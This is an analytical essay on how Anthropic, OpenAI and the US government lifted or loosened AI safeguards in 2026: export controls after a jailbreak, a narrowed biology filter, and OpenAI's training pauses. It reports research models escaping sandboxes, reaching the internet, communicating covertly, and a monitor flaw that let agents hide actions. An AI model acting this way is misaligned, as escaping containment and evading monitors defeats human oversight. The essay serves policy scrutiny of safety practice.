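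ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior, and found none. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* that the cyber safeguard held up under sustained pressure. But in the same article, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said that safeguards of this kind don't survive "even the laziest adversary".

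Amazon's finding doesn't fully support either man. Amazon's researchers got past the filter within days of launch, but Anthropic says what they reached was routine defensive work that the filter blocked only as part of its safety margin.

#### What the change cost and what came after

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more. The government lifted one restriction after Anthropic had tightened another, and the mistaken flags largely affected programmers, who had no part in the negotiations.

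On June 26 the department restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, while Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited group.

Neither side said what would trigger a reversal, but Anthropic proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it takes the user further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort, or is easier to find. A government could base a trigger on these scores by stating which action follows from each score. So far, Anthropic has promised immediate countermeasures for the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is a very late point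 to start countermeasures.

The government's handling of this had some merit. On June 12 it had a report from a credible company and didn't know what else the jailbreak could do. It imposed a temporary restriction, spent two weeks finding out more, and then lifted the restriction. Many provisional measures last for years because nobody goes back to review them. But the order was far broader than the reported problem. Sending every cybersecurity question to a weaker model for two weeks might have given the same protection against the jailbreak while letting hospitals and accountants keep using Fable 5.

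Later events make the June order look more like an overreaction. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to write code that exploits them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and that behavior had led the government to restrict the model less than three months earlier. Anthropic did not say whether the government had agreed to the change. Anthropic may have accepted a risk that officials would have refused in June, but the risk was more likely small all along, since weaker models could already do the same work.

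### The biology filter

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter on August 7. The company had chosen the filter and decided when to narrow it, and no government had to approve the change.

Anthropic had made the filter broad because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Good and bad uses can be very hard to separate. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, and a person planning to poison someone might ask some of the same questions as those scientists.

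Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise filter, which it says would have taken weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with nearly all biology blocked so that people with other uses for it could start using it. Because the wide filter was never an estimate of which questions were dangerous, narrowing it did not contradict any earlier finding, and Anthropic had less to explain than an agency that had once concluded that all those questions were risky.

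To narrow the filter, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and described the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Doctors could now get more help with clinical work. Requests about molecular design, virology and toxicology still went to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology.

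#### What the 85% measures

Anthropic reported that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. This is good evidence that legitimate users gained something, but no evidence that the filter remained safe.

Suppose the old filter blocked 100,000 biology questions a month, and 1,000 of them were dangerous. The new filter blocks 15,000. That is an 85% reduction whether those 15,000 include all 1,000 dangerous questions or only 500. Choosing at random which 15% of questions to keep blocking would achieve the same reduction while letting through about 850 dangerous questions.

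The *miss rate*, the share of dangerous requests that the filter fails to block, would distinguish these cases. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%. It does not appear to have published a miss rate for the biology filter elsewhere. In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as a fall in biology-related fallbacks of every kind, but in September it described the figure as a fall in blocked *benign* questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be right only if almost everything the old filter blocked was harmless.

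Keeping some test results secret is reasonable because they could help attackers, but a miss rate alone doesn't reveal which requests get through, and comparable results for cybersecurity are public. Anti-Abuse, summarizing the launch, reports that in an outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests and resisted 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. For biology, the company could give both filters the same set of dangerous requests and publish how many each one missed. If the new filter caught all of 3,000 requests, the rule of three would put its miss rate on requests of that kind below about 0.1%.

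The experts who commented on the rules assessed whether the company had set sensible limits. Their review was useful, but it did not test whether the filter could be bypassed, and no outside body is known to have tested that before August 7. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it described outside attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards but mentioned none for the biology filter. An independent test would have been especially valuable here because the company has large commercial hopes for biology.

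Even so, the August change is fairly easy to defend. An accurate explanation of a cholesterol test tells a malicious person almost nothing they couldn't already find, so allowing such questions could do little harm. The missing figure matters for borderline questions, where someone might disguise a research question as homework. TNW's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the timing striking because scientists had recently used AI to design working viruses. That work is a good reason to keep virology blocked, but it has little bearing on whether to explain a cholesterol test.

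Anthropic could restore the wide filter quickly because the classifier runs on its own servers, but it did not say what would make it do so. The Korea Times reports that in September the company said it had found examples in which its systems could have been used toward developing biological weapons, and that the claim met some skepticism. Nobody has publicly connected those examples to the narrower filter. If the company had named a trigger in August, it would have had to say in September whether the examples met it.

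### Vetted scientists and the later filters

The August change left professional biologists with the weaker models. Anthropic had already planned at launch to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. By late August the company had enrolled the first participants in an access program set up with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

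The program Anthropic built is more cautious than the plan. Members of the Life Sciences Verification Program use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so it can look back at what a vetted user did. The program was small at first and open only to American organizations. By November, life scientists could apply for access.

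Some of Anthropic's results suggest what other researchers were missing. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, often the first step in making a drug, and two outside organizations tested the designs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Fable 5.1 still blocks professional work of this kind. The same skill might help someone design a toxin, so the block may well be justified, but what it withholds from researchers can now be judged from test results rather than guesses about undiscovered treatments.

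Anthropic went on loosening the public filters. It reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's. In November it released Fable 5.2. In early testing, the new version had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 and about 40% fewer biology blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Put together, the changes are larger than any one announcement suggests:

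| Filter | First reduction | Further reduction in Fable 5.2 | Blocks remaining, as a share of the earlier Fable 5 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | About 60% | About 60% | 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% |
| Biology | About 85% | About 40% | 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% |

These totals are rough, because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and in slightly different ways. Most of the blocks that were removed were probably false alarms. The company says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, the previous version. But it would take a comparison with the June filters to show whether small losses in robustness had built up.

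The models behind the filters have also improved. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A dangerous request that the filters miss now gets a better answer, so a filter with the same miss rate allows more harm than before. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. These outside tests are evidence about what the model does, but the claim that the filters are robust still relies on Anthropic's own account.

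### OpenAI's return to training

OpenAI's restriction applied to its own researchers. The danger was that a model would do damage while the company was still training or testing it, as in July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with several pauses, some overlapping. In the table, *reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for good results.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How the work resumed |
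|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Staff reviewed each type of work separately |
| From August 7 | Work on Astra, its coming model, that did not meet stricter security controls | Each piece of work could resume once it met them |
| Announced on August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring |
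| From about September 20 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI repaired flaws, barred internet access and restarted on October 1 |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the August pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its development over safety. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. No regulator ordered the pause or the longer hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was following its own safety framework when it slowed work on Astra, and a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

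In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to September 2. But according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, so the pause began on September 20. If the earlier date were right, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing. The incident almost certainly happened on or about September 20, and the "2" is probably a "20" with the zero missing.

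#### Tests that found flaws

OpenAI used the pause to attack its own defenses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services, that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found unauthorized ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its networks, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down the models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the tests protected outsiders as well.

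The tests found many flaws, which counts in their favor. But testers rarely find every flaw before they stop, so the important question is how many remained.

A method that biologists use to count fish offers a way to estimate that. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws there are. That makes about 20 in total:

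12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Teams of agents built on the same model would tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI has not published the figures needed for this calculation, and its announcement does not indicate how much its testers might have missed.

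In the announcement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI reported finding no way onto the internet that an agent could use both easily and without the monitors noticing. A route that is difficult to use could still exist, as could an easy one that the monitors would notice. The easy route would be tolerable if the monitors are reliable and staff respond in time.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system earlier in 2026. On October 22 they said they had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

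This doesn't mean that the fixes failed. OpenAI has good reason to want them to work, since another escape would be expensive and humiliating. But it also had a reason to restart soon, and it had made a similar judgment in August, when it strengthened and tested its research environments and then resumed training. Within weeks, a model was on the internet again. The access was limited and OpenAI contained it, but the August decision is still the most relevant evidence of how well the company can tell when its defenses are ready.

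#### A rule for stopping

The ban on internet access during frontier training is the main limit on the October restart. It is sensible because it removes the most direct way for a model to reach outsiders, and staff can test whether it works. OpenAI did not describe the restart as happening in stages. It had moved more slowly after the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that the company assessed pieces of work individually before letting them resume, and that a significant number were still paused in mid-August.

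OpenAI does have an unusually clear rule for stopping a specific activity. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, detectors scan a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

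This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an experiment, requires certainty that the alarm is false, and has a deadline. But the teams are only "expected" to act, nobody has said who may restart the work afterwards, and the rule does nothing about activity that the detectors miss. Even so, it handles doubt better than anything in the two Anthropic cases. OpenAI has not said whether it applied a comparable standard on October 1, when it resumed all the experiments, or how certain it had to be that its defenses worked.

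OpenAI announced the restart of training on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to ask about it beforehand. By the time of the announcement, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity involving its agents. Those organizations had an interest in whether the training resumed but no say in the decision.

### Where each decision was strongest and weakest

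| | Export controls | Biology filter | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the restriction was for | Closing a reported jailbreak, and perhaps keeping the models from foreign intelligence services | Preventing help with biological weapons until a more precise filter was ready | Keeping models in training from attacking outside systems |
| Who had to prove what | Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department, by no public standard | Anthropic had to satisfy itself that the filter still "generally" worked | OpenAI had to satisfy itself that its defenses were ready |
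| Main evidence | Weaker models could do the same; a new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the technique | About 85% fewer fallbacks, with no miss rate | Agents attacked the defenses, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found |
| Who checked it | CAISI | Outside experts commented on the rules; no known outside test | METR and Redwood had found flaws earlier but had not verified the fixes |
| How the change was limited | Selected users of Mythos 5 came first; Fable 5 returned with a tighter filter | Research topics stayed blocked | No internet access during training |
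| What would reverse it | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | An unresolved serious alert pauses that activity |
| What has happened since | Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities | Vetted access opened, and the filter narrowed again | OpenAI disclosed the restart after three weeks |

The export-control decision did best on independent testing. CAISI, which had no product to sell, tested the safeguards before the models became available again. The decision did worst on setting a standard. Another developer with the same problem can't tell from this case what it would have to show, or even which danger the government had in mind.

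Anthropic was best at choosing what to loosen in the biology filter. It unblocked the questions with the least potential for harm, kept the block on research, and later gave professionals a separate way to get access. It was weakest at providing evidence. It published the figure that mattered to frustrated users but no measure of the requests the filter missed, which mattered to everyone else. Anthropic needed some such measure to verify the filter.

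OpenAI did best on reversal, with a rule that requires a pause within half an hour when there is doubt. It did worst on the independent check. This is more serious than the lack of a miss rate in the biology case, because a containment mistake could give a model with advanced hacking skills access to other people's computers, while a mistake about a textbook question would probably do little harm. METR and Redwood already knew the system and had found flaws in it. OpenAI could have asked them to confirm the fixes before October 1, though this would have made the pause longer.
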